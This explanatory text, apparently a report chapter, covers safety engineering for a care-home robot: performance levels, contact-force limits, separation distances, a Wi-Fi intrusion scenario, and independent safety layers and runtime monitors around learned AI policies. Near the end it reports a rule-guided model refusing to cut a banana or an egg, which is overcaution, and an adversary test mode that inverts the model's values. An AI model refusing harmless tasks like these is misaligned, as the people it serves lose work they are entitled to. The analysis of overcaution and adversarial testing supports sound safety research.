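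One of the four situations closely resembles the corridor. A driverless vehicle in a factory hits someone, who could suffer bruising or a simple fracture. On a two-level scale, 40% of the participants rated this injury slight and 60% rated it serious. With frequent exposure and little chance of avoidance, the risk graph gives PL c for a slight injury and PL e for a serious one. The maximum failure rate is 30 times as high for PL c as for PL e, and competent people disagreed about the severity rating that decides between them.

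The participants in that experiment worked alone, whereas ISO recommends a team that reaches a consensus. However, groups also produced different results when they assessed the same control function in *Risk estimation studies in the context of a machine control function* (Hietikko, Malm and Alanen, 2011).

The estimate also depends on the method. In a study for the Quebec research institute IRSST, researchers compared 31 tools for estimating risk and classed 9 as giving low estimates, 8 intermediate and 14 high. Malm and colleagues collected 299 estimates made with the methods of both ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. They concluded that it is arguable whether either method gives the right answer, and that each industry would at least have to calibrate the method to its own level of risk. For example, the method for earth-moving machinery resembles the ISO 13849-1 graph but gives results one level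 lower. Even if assessors using the same method agreed with one another, they could all have chosen the wrong level.

Some risk assessment methods multiply or add ranks, although ranks give only an order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises a common form of failure analysis that multiplies ranks for severity and other factors. An injury ranked 8 isn't twice as bad as one ranked 4, so the product has no clear meaning. One method in ISO's guide adds scores for frequency of exposure, probability of the event and difficulty of avoidance. Hourly exposure to a part that never fails, with no chance of escape, scores 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. Monthly exposure to a part that is bound to fail, with some chance of escape, also scores 11 (3 + 5 + 3), although most engineers would worry more about it.

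ISO's guide acknowledges that different teams won't always get the same detailed results, but says the benefit comes from "the discipline of the process rather than the precision of the results" and that effort is better spent on reducing risks than on measuring them exactly. This reasoning is good for most of the assessment, because a team that has listed the cleaner's fingers and the slipping cup can fix both problems, whatever numbers it gives them. It is weaker for the performance level, because the manufacturer will build and pay for whichever level the team chooses. Malm and colleagues cite a 1999 finding that 40% of the faults behind incidents with programmable electronic systems arose while people were specifying the safety requirements.

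The assessor can at least find out which judgements matter by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the required level changes. In the corridor example, changing "serious" to "slight" lowers it by two levels, so she should look for data on injury severity before debating the other answers. She should also record her reasons for each answer so that someone outside the company can challenge them.

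### Levels that a committee has already set

A type C standard can also set the required level in advance. The industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-1:2025, sets one for each of two classes of robot. A Class I robot has a manipulator mass of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a top speed of 250 mm/s. Its safety functions need at least PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2. The 2011 edition required PL d for every robot, and Hartmann and colleagues expect the change to make safety cheaper for small robots.

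Ferraro and colleagues stress that the class depends on what the robot could do with its safety functions switched off, so a manufacturer can't move a fast robot into Class I with a software speed limit. If the arm's base moves, the base's mass counts too, which puts most mobile robots in Class II. They also warn that a Class I arm may need PL c or higher if its task is dangerous. For example, a small, slow arm might need it to hold a kettle over someone's lap.

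The second part of the standard sets levels for individual functions. According to IBF Solutions, the default is PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. The lower level for the emergency stop makes some sense, because it backs up the other safeguards and works only if someone presses it. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new first part requires more than 20 functions, up from just a few in 2011.

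The care-home robot is outside the scope of this standard, but its 12 kg arm and its speed would both put it in Class II, with PL d for the stop. That matches the risk graph's result for the able nurse but is one level below the result for the frail resident. A manufacturer that copied PL d from the standard would also adopt its assumptions about who might be in a robot's way in a factory.

### When someone switches the safeguard off

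Performance levels describe parts that fail by chance. Suppose an intruder gets into the care-home robot through the building's Wi-Fi and changes the distance at which it starts to brake from 1.5 m to 0.2 m. The scanner, controller and brakes still work, and the calculated failure rate has not changed, but the robot now stops too late. Redundancy may not help, because an intruder with the right password can change both channels.

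The 2011 edition of the industrial standard didn't mention cyber threats, but the 2025 edition requires manufacturers to assess them. Hartmann and colleagues explain that manufacturers who find a threat that could create a security risk must take measures such as authenticating users and encrypting connections. The Robot Report notes that the requirements apply only as far as cybersecurity affects the robot's safety, so they wouldn't cover the theft of camera footage of residents. For robots outside the industrial standard, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires protection against corruption of safety-related software and data.

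The new edition also calls for ways to verify safety settings, such as a checksum, a short number that is computed from the settings and changes when they do. A checksum is good at revealing accidental changes, but an intruder who can rewrite the settings may also be able to recompute the number, so the robot still has to check who is making the change.

The order of risk reduction applies here too. The manufacturer could make the braking distance adjustable only with a physical key on the robot, and use the gears to limit the top speed. An intruder on the Wi-Fi could then delay the robot or send it to the wrong place, but couldn't make it exceed that speed or brake later.

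## Keeping distance and limiting the force of contact

As the intruder example showed, a protective stop can come too late even when every component works, so the manufacturer has to calculate how far from a person the robot must start braking. It also has to decide how hard the arm may touch people, because a robot can't hand over a cup without coming within a person's reach. The industrial robot standard has a method for each problem, but the committee that wrote it had factory workers in mind.

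### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

For years, manufacturers have sold "collaborative robots", or cobots, mostly light, rounded arms that work beside people without a fence. In 2016, ISO published detailed rules for them in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplemented ISO 10218. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot applications, absorbed most of that specification but dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to Packaging News' *What's in a name*, the new edition explicitly states that it does not use the term.

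Under the new wording, only an application can be collaborative. The application includes the robot, its tool, the objects it handles, its program and the machines around it. This matters because a light, rounded arm can still be dangerous if it holds a sharp tool. Suppose the care-home robot's arm presses on someone with a force of 10 N, roughly the weight of a litre of water. She would hardly notice if only the arm's smooth, rounded shell touched her. But if the arm held a knife whose point had an area of 0.01 cm², the same force would produce a pressure of 1,000 N/cm². Fraunhofer's *Muster-Messprotokoll* (2022), a German template for recording contact measurements, gives a limit of 140 N/cm² for a clamped neck muscle.

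Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that people who believe cobots are safe by design may take too few precautions. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV, similarly noted earlier, in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), that the term "lightweight robot" alone gives no information about safety. Manufacturing Dive expects the new wording to change how companies design, certify and market these machines. When a brochure advertises a "collaborative robot", the care home's manager should ask what the robot will carry and who will be near it.

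ISO/TS 15066 described four ways for people and robots to share a space. In one, the robot stands still while a person is in its working area, and in another, the person guides the arm by hand. The other two let the robot move on its own near people, so they matter most for the care-home robot. With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot keeps far enough away to stop before contact. *Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits.

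### How far away braking must begin

The formula for separation adds up everything that can close the gap between the robot and a person before the robot has stopped:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person walks towards the robot while it reacts and brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot travels while it reacts, before the brakes take effect.
- Ss is how far it travels while braking.
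- C is how far part of a person's body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zd allows for error in the sensor's measurement of where the person is.
- Zr allows for error in the robot's estimate of its own position.

Machinery standards commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. Suppose that the care-home robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.0 m/s, and that the last three terms come to 0.17 m. If it brakes equally hard from 0.5 m/s, it stops in 0.2 seconds.

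| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walking, Sh | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m | 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m |
| Robot's reaction, Sr | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's braking, Ss | 0.20 m | 0.05 m |
| Allowances, C + Zd + Zr | 0.17 m | 0.17 m |
| Distance needed, S | 1.27 m | 0.75 m |

The person's own walking accounts for most of the distance at either speed, so hard braking is especially valuable because it gives her less time to approach as well as shortening the robot's path. The robot in the table brakes at 2.5 m/s², twice as hard as in the earlier example of the stop button. With the gentler braking, it would need 2.11 m instead of 1.27 m. The sealed lid on the cup prevents scalds and also lets the robot brake harder without spilling the tea.

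In a corridor 1.8 m wide, a robot 0.5 m wide and a person of about the same width can be at most 0.8 m apart. That is barely enough room for the robot to pass at 0.5 m/s, and not enough at full speed. The robot would have to slow down for almost everyone it met, and the manufacturer should allow for that when estimating delivery times.

The assumptions about people fit a factory better than a care home. If a visiting child runs at 3 m/s, the distance needed at the robot's full speed rises to 1.97 m. A resident with a walking frame moves much more slowly than 1.6 m/s, but the robot can't use a shorter distance for her unless it can reliably identify her and rule out a fall towards it. The 0.17 m allowance may also be too small, because a scanner near the floor detects a resident's feet but not a hand stretched out above it, and her reach could add more than half a metre.

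Separation monitoring doesn't prevent every collision, since a person can still walk into the robot after it has stopped. It also can't cover the handover of a cup. Even if the robot moves so slowly that it stops almost instantly once the brakes act, the formula requires a distance of 0.33 m, which is the 0.17 m of allowances plus the 0.16 m that a person can walk in the reaction time. To deliver the cup, the arm has to come closer than that while the resident is free to move, so the manufacturer has to plan for contact.

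### Two kinds of contact

The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *quasi-static contact*, the robot clamps or crushes a body part that can't move away, such as a hand between the gripper and a table. In *transient contact*, the robot strikes a body part that is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits for transient contact are at least twice those for quasi-static contact, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

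*ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) points out that the specification defined quasi-static and transient contact in two ways, by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the force lasts. Suppose the gripper presses a resident's fingers against a table with 200 N for 0.3 seconds and then lets go. The limit for a hand is 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact. The robot fails if the contact is classed as quasi-static because the fingers are trapped, but passes if it is classed as transient because the force is brief. In 2017, DGUV took a version of the second view, comparing brief peaks with the higher limit even when a body part is trapped.

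For residents, the manufacturer should use the stricter reading, because some will be slow to pull a hand away or unable to. DGUV also requires that anyone trapped by a robot be able to get free, for example with a switch that releases the arm's brakes. A resident with dementia may not find that switch or understand what it is for, so the gripper should open by itself when it meets unexpected resistance.

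Each kind of contact has a pressure limit and a force limit, and the robot must meet both. The pressure limit protects the skin from edges and points. The force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue while the pressure on the skin stays low.

### How fast the arm may move

Contact force arises only when a robot's arm hits something, so an engineer has to translate a force limit into a speed limit for the moving arm. Zanella and colleagues do this with a simple model that treats the arm and the body part as two masses and the tissue between them as a spring.

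The arm, with mass mR, approaches at speed v, and the body part, with mass mH, is at rest. When they touch, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up while the tissue between them compresses. The compression and the force are greatest when both are moving at the same speed, which conservation of momentum puts at mR × v / (mR + mH). By then the pair has lost kinetic energy of ½ × m × v², where m is the *reduced mass*:

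m = (mR × mH) / (mR + mH)

In the model, all of this energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy of F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

v = F / √(k × m)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reprints the specification's values for the body. The chest has a quasi-static limit of 140 N, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The limit doubles to 280 N for transient contact. Under the specification, the robot's effective mass is half the moving mass of the arm, plus the load, which for the care-home robot is 12 / 2 + 2 = 8 kg. The reduced mass is then 8 × 40 / 48 = 6.67 kg. With the stiffness converted to 25,000 N/m, the permitted speed is 280 / √(25,000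 × 6.67), or about 0.69 m/s. At that speed the chest would compress by about 11 mm.

The same calculation for other body parts produces very different speeds. The last column uses the quasi-static limit and treats the trapped body part as infinitely heavy, because it can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the mass this way, although ISO/TS 15066 lowers only the force.

| Body part | Quasi-static limit | Highest arm speed, free to recoil | Highest arm speed, trapped |
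|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 0.69 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 0.85 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| Lower arm | 160 N | 1.26 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 0.39 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

A robot arm may move fast near a free hand, because the hand weighs little and gets knocked aside. If the hand is against a table, the arm may move at only about an eighth of that speed. The manufacturer can gain a lot by planning the arm's path so that the arm approaches tables and bed rails slowly, or from a direction that leaves room for fingers.

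The head needs stricter treatment. For the face, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi's table lists a force limit of 65 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a mass of 4.4 kg, which permit only 0.14 m/s if the force limit is not doubled. DGUV wants integrators to design the layout so that the robot cannot contact the head, even under foreseeable misuse, and never to let it touch the eyes or larynx. That is feasible at a workbench where adults stand, but in a care home the tray may be level with the face of a seated resident or a six-year-old.

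### When the model misleads

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the arm and the person. If a resident walks into the arm at 0.5 m/s, only 0.19 m/s of the chest limit remains for the arm. The result holds only if the base is standing still, because a moving base adds its own speed and mass to the impact.

Contact force is much harder to limit for the base than for the arm. When the robot rolls into someone's shin, all 60 kg of it move together, and the values for the lower leg then allow only 0.18 m/s. At full speed, the predicted force is about 1,400 N, against a limit of 260 N. Padding could in principle bring the force down to the limit, but even an ideal spring would have to compress by about 13 cm. The manufacturer should therefore use separation monitoring for the driving base, and force limiting only for the arm when the base has stopped.

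A softer arm is allowed to move faster. A cover as stiff as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit for chest contact from 0.69 to about 0.97 m/s, provided the cover could also compress by 11 mm. Zanella and colleagues also note that where pressure sets the limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. The permitted speed stops rising once the arm reaches the separate force limit.

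The rule of half the arm's mass plus the load is crude too, because the inertia a person feels depends on how the arm is bent and which way it is moving. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule was often too cautious, but add that it can underestimate the mass in some positions. If the care-home robot's effective mass were really 12 kg instead of 8 kg, an arm moving at the supposedly safe 0.69 m/s would hit the chest with about 330 N, well over the 280 N limit. An engineer can calculate the effective mass for each position from a model of the arm, but must know what the arm is carrying.

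Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose using software to reduce a robot arm's effective mass. Their controller makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and in simulations of two robot arms it allowed higher speeds within the limits. If a manufacturer relied on this, the controller would become part of a safety function, which would have to meet the required performance level.

The arm has to be moving slowly before it touches anyone, even if it stops when it detects a collision. In the chest example, the force peaks about 0.03 seconds after first contact, before a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds has begun to brake. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) cites findings that stopping on contact is too slow to reduce the first spike of force much. Stopping still helps afterward, because it keeps the arm from continuing to push.

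But a robot that always moves as though contact were about to happen is slow even in an empty room. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes earlier work that switches between keeping distance and limiting the force of contact, depending on how far away people are. The care-home robot could drive at 1.0 m/s while everyone is more than 1.27 m away, slow down as someone comes closer, and stop its base before the arm reaches out at a speed that limits the force of contact. This switching would also be a safety function, like the slowdown near people described earlier.

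### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits rest largely on a study that DGUV commissioned from the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz. DGUV describes the sample as 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. The researchers wanted to find each person's pain threshold, the lowest pressure that felt painful, at 29 points on the body that matter for safety at work.

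According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the researchers fixed each volunteer in a test jig, seated or standing, so that the body couldn't move away. A machine then pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against one of the points and increased the load almost steadily. It recorded the total force and the pressure distribution. DGUV reports that the researchers measured every point three times. Committees could derive limits from the resulting map of thresholds. In Fraunhofer's template, for example, the pressure limit is 110 N/cm² at the temple and 130 N/cm² in the middle of the forehead.

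*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* stresses that the pressure limits apply only when a semi-sharp part of a robot clamps the body. The Mainz researchers did not test impacts from a moving arm on people, and *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the limits for impacts came from literature surveys. The 280 N in the chest calculation therefore has a weaker basis than a table of exact numbers might suggest.

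Later researchers tested impacts as well as clamping. They gradually increased the strength of both on volunteers and stopped each test series at the first slight pain (DGUV, 2019). They finished the last study in October 2019 and concluded that they had enough data for reliable limits at every body location in the specification. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the research institute that ran these studies, used a pendulum for the impacts and the same kind of pressing device as in Mainz for the clamping. It also ran a pilot study on the onset of injury and noted that impacts to the head and neck were not allowed at the time.

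DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes an effort to put verified limits into ISO 10218-2. But Hartmann and colleagues and Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition kept the values from 2016. The newer data would also affect the model's other inputs. DGUV (2022) reports that researchers found the stiffness of some body regions differs from that of the springs in common measuring devices, so testers have to convert their readings. If a resident's chest were twice as stiff as the table assumes, the permitted speed would fall from 0.69 to 0.49 m/s.

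### Frail residents and children

None of the Mainz volunteers was a child, and none was as old or as frail as a typical care home resident. This matters because the limits use pain as a stand-in for injury. Zanella and colleagues explain that people feel pain at lower loads than those that cause mild injury, so a contact that doesn't hurt shouldn't injure. They add that committees don't use injury data directly because there is hardly any good data on mild injuries in living people, since most estimates come from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents.

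The reasoning is sound for a healthy welder, but a resident's thin skin may tear under pressure she barely feels, and a resident with nerve damage may feel nothing at all. Brittle bones further narrow the gap between pain and injury. None of the studies described here shows how much lower the limits should be for such people, so halving them, for instance, would be a guess.

A resident in an armchair counts as trapped, because the chair back stops her from recoiling from a blow to the chest as a standing worker could. For her, the relevant speed in the table is therefore 0.31 m/s instead of 0.69 m/s, before any allowance for frailty.

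Entering a smaller person's mass into the formula can even make the robot more dangerous. If a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg and the engineer changes nothing else, the permitted speed rises from 0.69 to 0.84 m/s, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily. The formula gives the correct peak force, but the 280 N limit is too high for a child. The blow would also push the child backwards at 0.37 m/s, about three times as fast as it would push the adult.

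That push can also make a person fall. The force limits protect the tissue at the point of contact but do not account for balance, so DGUV adds that the robot must not knock the operator over. If a resident weighs 50 kg and stands with her centre of gravity 10 cm in front of her heels, a steady push of about 40 N against her chest, at a height of 1.2 m, will tip her backwards unless she takes a step. The quasi-static limit for the chest is 140 N, so a push at less than a third of the permitted force could make her fall and break her hip. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate, much lower limit for steady pushes on people who are standing.

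### What is compulsory

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 combines binding requirements with advice, and it is easy to confuse them. In a standard, a *normative* annex is binding on anyone who claims to follow it, while an *informative* annex offers guidance. Hartmann and colleagues set out the status of each part:

| Part of ISO 10218-2:2025 | Status |
|---|---|
| Measuring force and pressure where the application relies on force limiting | Required by the main text |
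| Formula for the separation distance (Annex L) | Normative |
| Table of force and pressure limits (Annex M) | Informative |
| Method for measuring contact (Annex N) | Informative |

An integrator who relies on force limiting must therefore measure the contact, but the table with which nearly everyone will compare the result is informative, not binding. The main text refers to the table, so an integrator who ignored it would need a good justification. The informative status allows integrators to use better data as they appear. It also allows a manufacturer to argue for a higher limit than the table gives, and an assessor should then ask for strong evidence.

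The care-home robot's manufacturer can't rely on the table, because ISO (2025) excludes places open to the public from both Part 1 and Part 2. DGUV's guidance also excludes service and household robots. The manufacturer can use the formulas, since the physics of a collision is the same in a care home, but it has to establish and justify its own limits for residents.

Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition now requires the instruction handbook to list the limits, contact areas and effective masses used for any force limiting, and the stopping distances used for any separation monitoring. The home's manager can ask for the same figures in the purchase agreement. If the manufacturer gives 280 N as its limit for a resident's chest, she will know that it copied the figure for a factory worker.

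## Making robots driven by learned models safe

The calculations for separation and contact assume that an engineer wrote the robot's program and knows roughly what it will do. The manufacturer might replace that program with a learned policy, a controller that developers train on data. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the kind of system the manufacturer might buy from Google DeepMind. One model talks to people, observes the room and plans the steps of a task. A second model turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. A carer could then tell the robot to "take Mrs Evans her tea" even if nobody had programmed that errand.

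### Why a learned policy is hard to assess

A risk assessment under ISO 12100 starts from the machine's limits and tasks, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a learned policy does. Its developers have the training data and an enormous set of numbers, but none of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "slow down at the dining-room door", so an assessor can't determine the robot's behaviour by inspecting them. A few trials aren't enough either, because a small change in the input, such as low sunlight or a patterned dressing gown, can change what the robot does.

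Mint describes traditional industrial robots as deterministic and AI-driven humanoids as probabilistic. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues that many safety practices assume pre-programmed movements, whose worst case an assessor can bound and document. Sharif co-runs 3Laws, a safety-software company, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the claim seems right. "Probabilistic" is slightly misleading, though, because developers can make a trained network give exactly the same output whenever it receives the same input. A robot in a care home will almost never receive the same input twice, so this repeatability doesn't help the assessor much.

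### Harm from force and harm from meaning

*Physical safety* is about harm from things like speed, force and heat, while *semantic safety* is about harm that depends on what objects are and who is involved. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic safety as the many common-sense constraints that are hard to list exhaustively. For example, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

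Suppose one resident has trouble swallowing and must have thickened drinks. The care-home robot approaches slowly, stops at the right distance and gently hands her ordinary tea, and she chokes. The same movement would have been safe with a resident who can swallow normally. Giving someone another resident's pills is a similar error. No force sensor or laser scanner would detect anything wrong in either case.

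### A simple layer around an unrated policy

The manufacturer does not have to certify the policy for physical safety. In the risk assessment, engineers assume that the policy may command the worst possible movement at any moment, such as driving at full speed into a resident's back. They put a much simpler system between the policy and the motors to limit speed, force and the space the robot may enter. Only this system has to reach PL e, the performance level that the corridor collision required. Engineers can verify it because it consists of little more than a scanner, some comparisons and a way to cut the power.

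The safety layer must be independent of the policy. It must have final control over every motor command, and the policy must not be able to change its settings. It also needs its own way of detecting people. If both relied on the same camera network and it missed a resident, both would fail, just as spilled tea can disable both channels of a stop.

Mint reports that Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data and stops the robot when conditions aren't safe. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the paper that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and with more context. More context should mean fewer needless stops, but somebody has to verify any context the safety system relies on. Sharif's proposal for safety zones that grow and shrink as people and robots move involves the same trade-off.

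#### Monitors with a fallback

One version of the layer is a *runtime monitor* with a fallback controller. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the fallback could still bring the robot to a safe state if it took over one step later. The monitor passes the policy's commands through as long as the fallback could, and otherwise switches control to the fallback.

The simplest fallback for the care-home robot is to brake. At 1.0 m/s, it travels 0.1 m before the brakes act and another 0.2 m while braking at 2.5 m/s². If the monitor runs every 0.05 seconds, the robot also travels 0.05 m between checks. The monitor must therefore start the braking while a parked trolley is still at least 0.35 m away, regardless of the policy's confidence.

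This works only if the fallback is safe. The care-home robot stays upright without power, so stopping is usually fine, provided the gripper keeps hold of the cup. A robot that has to balance may fall if it cuts the power.

The monitor may also startle residents, because the policy can drive at full speed until the last safe moment, when the robot brakes as hard as it can.

#### Control barrier functions

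A *control barrier function* lets the layer slow the robot gradually. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safely inside its limits, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The layer allows only commands that satisfy this inequality:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. When h is large, the robot may approach the edge quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted approach slows, and at the edge h may not fall any further. If h starts above zero and the inequality always holds, then after time t it is at least h(0) × e^(−αt), which is never negative. A cup of tea cools in the same way, approaching room temperature without dropping below it.

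For a braking example in one dimension, let d be the distance to a parked trolley, v the robot's speed and a its hardest braking, 2.5 m/s². The robot needs v² / (2a) to stop, so the distance it has to spare is:

h = d − v² / (2a)

Let u be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance to the trolley shrinks at a rate of v, and the stopping distance changes at a rate of v × u / a. So dh/dt = −v − v × u / a. Putting this into the inequality and solving for u gives:

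u ≤ a × (α × h / v − 1)

The table gives examples of this at 1.0 m/s with α set to 1 per second. Each row is a separate situation, because a robot making one continuous approach would already have slowed down.

| Distance to trolley, d | Distance to spare, h | What the layer requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.0 m | No acceleration |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m | Braking of at least 0.5 m/s² |
| 0.6 m | 0.4 m | Braking of at least 1.5 m/s² |
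| 0.2 m | 0 m | Full braking, 2.5 m/s² |

If the policy's command already brakes the robot hard enough, the safety layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the inequality. The policy still determines where the robot goes and how, within the limits.

A trolley is an easy case because it doesn't move, and the example leaves out the robot's reaction time. For people, the engineer could define h as the actual distance minus the separation distance from the previous section, which was 1.27 m at full speed. That distance allows for walking and reaction time. A resident who steps out of a doorway 0.5 m in front of the robot would make h negative at once. The mathematical guarantee then no longer holds, and the layer can only brake as hard as possible.

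The guarantee also holds only if the numbers in the model are accurate. If a wet floor limits braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.33 m to stop from full speed, not 0.2 m. The engineer should use the braking limit for the most slippery floor in the building, even though this makes the robot slower everywhere else.

#### What the layer lets through

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *LEASH* (2026) that barrier functions and similar methods address only hazards that someone can specify in advance as constraints on the robot's state. A robot can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. For the care-home robot, neither the pills nor the unthickened tea changes d or v, so the layer blocks neither.

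The manufacturer can guard against some semantic hazards with ordinary checks. For example, a reader on the gripper could compare the barcodes on a pill cup and the resident's wristband, and a lock could keep the cup closed unless they match. An engineer can rate that reader and lock like any other safety function. But this works only for hazards someone has thought of, and nobody is likely to write a check for a resident who asks the robot to drape her wet cardigan over a heater.

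### Machine learning inside the safety function

A manufacturer may also want to use machine learning in the safety layer itself. A learned model that processes camera images might detect an outstretched hand that a scanner near the floor would miss.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions keep safe, and in the design of safety functions. The camera network that detects hands is an example of the first use, and a learned policy with a simple layer around it is an example of the second. The report describes risk factors, methods and processes for all three. Because it is a technical report, it contains information for manufacturers but no requirements they can certify against.

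ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add the requirements that its predecessor lacks. They will be in *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which was registered as a project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* assigns guidance to Part 2, including on terminology, risk factors and architectures. The series keeps its predecessor's three uses of AI, and ISO/IEC also plan to cover how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A manufacturer designing a robot now shouldn't plan on having the complete series in time.

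The first use is difficult because engineers calculate a performance level largely from how often parts break. A network that fails to recognise a man sitting under a blanket hasn't broken, but it may miss him every time he sits that way, and a second copy of the network would miss him too. The earlier calculation for two channels, that both rarely fail on the same day, therefore doesn't apply to such errors.

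Parada reports that the planning model in Gemini Robotics 2 is better at detecting people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind (2026) claims "significant gains" in monitoring human safety. These improvements are useful, but outperforming the previous model does not establish a performance level, so the care-home robot would still need its scanner.

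### Constitutions for robots

For semantic hazards, researchers have returned to written rules. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind recall that in 2009 roboticists dismissed Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Developers can now put English rules into a language model's instructions. The team calls such a set of rules a *robot constitution*. They generated constitutions from examples of things going wrong and built the ASIMOV benchmark to test them.

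One part of the benchmark started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices from videos that robots and people had recorded. A model suggested a change to make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each context, and a rule to prevent the bad outcome. In one example, the generator added a chainsaw to a table, and the resulting rule forbade the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

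Another part used 338,265 injury reports from US hospitals in 2023, which a model rewrote as short scenarios. A third part consisted of dilemmas, some inspired by science fiction. Altogether the researchers produced nearly three million instructions. People labelled 1,140 of them, all from the set reserved for evaluation, as desirable or undesirable.

The researchers built a constitution by merging thousands of generated rules, leaving out duplicates and rules that introduced ethical conflicts. They could then improve it by *auto-amending*, in which a model repeatedly invents a situation that breaks a rule and rewrites the rule to cover it.

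The score was the percentage of cases in which the model's judgement agreed with the human label. The researchers measured this normally and in an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
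| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Two "good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The published top score of 84.3% is the average of the two figures in the last row. The constitution in that row beat having no rules by only about four percentage points in normal mode, and two short rules did slightly better. It is also about as long as a short novel, so the care home's manager could hardly check it. Its main advantage was in adversary mode, where specific rules left the model less to interpret. The 33.6% scored without rules in that mode isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers had to ask that model a different question.

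Asimov's laws raised the normal score by 1.5 points, which could be chance with so few human labels, and amending the laws lowered the score. Even at the best normal scores, the model disagreed with people in more than one case in ten. The researchers deliberately looked for risky situations, so this rate doesn't show how often a tea delivery would go wrong.

#### Whether this escapes the faults of fixed rules

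Unlike Asimov's laws, which give little guidance on ordinary life, a generated constitution can include rules about stoves, cables and wet floors. People can also edit it. A care home, for example, could add a rule that residents with a blue wristband get only thickened drinks. The model can cite the rule behind a refusal, so staff can see what to change.

But the model still has to interpret the words, and "fragile" proved as vague as "injure". In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because one rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing. When the researchers automatically amended the First Law, the amendments introduced the idea of minimising harm. This is more realistic than forbidding all harm, but someone still has to decide how different harms compare.

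Sermanet and colleagues acknowledged that rules can still conflict, that no constitution will cover every case, and that the model needs common sense to apply one. They intended their constitutions for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees. They also proposed running the constitution in a separate, protected "safety brain" that checks the main model's commands, but did not build the complete system.

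### Later ASIMOV tests

Judging a written instruction is easier than noticing danger in time to act. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests both abilities with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which contains 319 written scenarios based on hospital reports, 287 generated videos, and 164 pictures that are each paired with a physical limit of the robot, such as a maximum load. Five people rated each written scenario and video, and the researchers discarded those on which raters disagreed too much.

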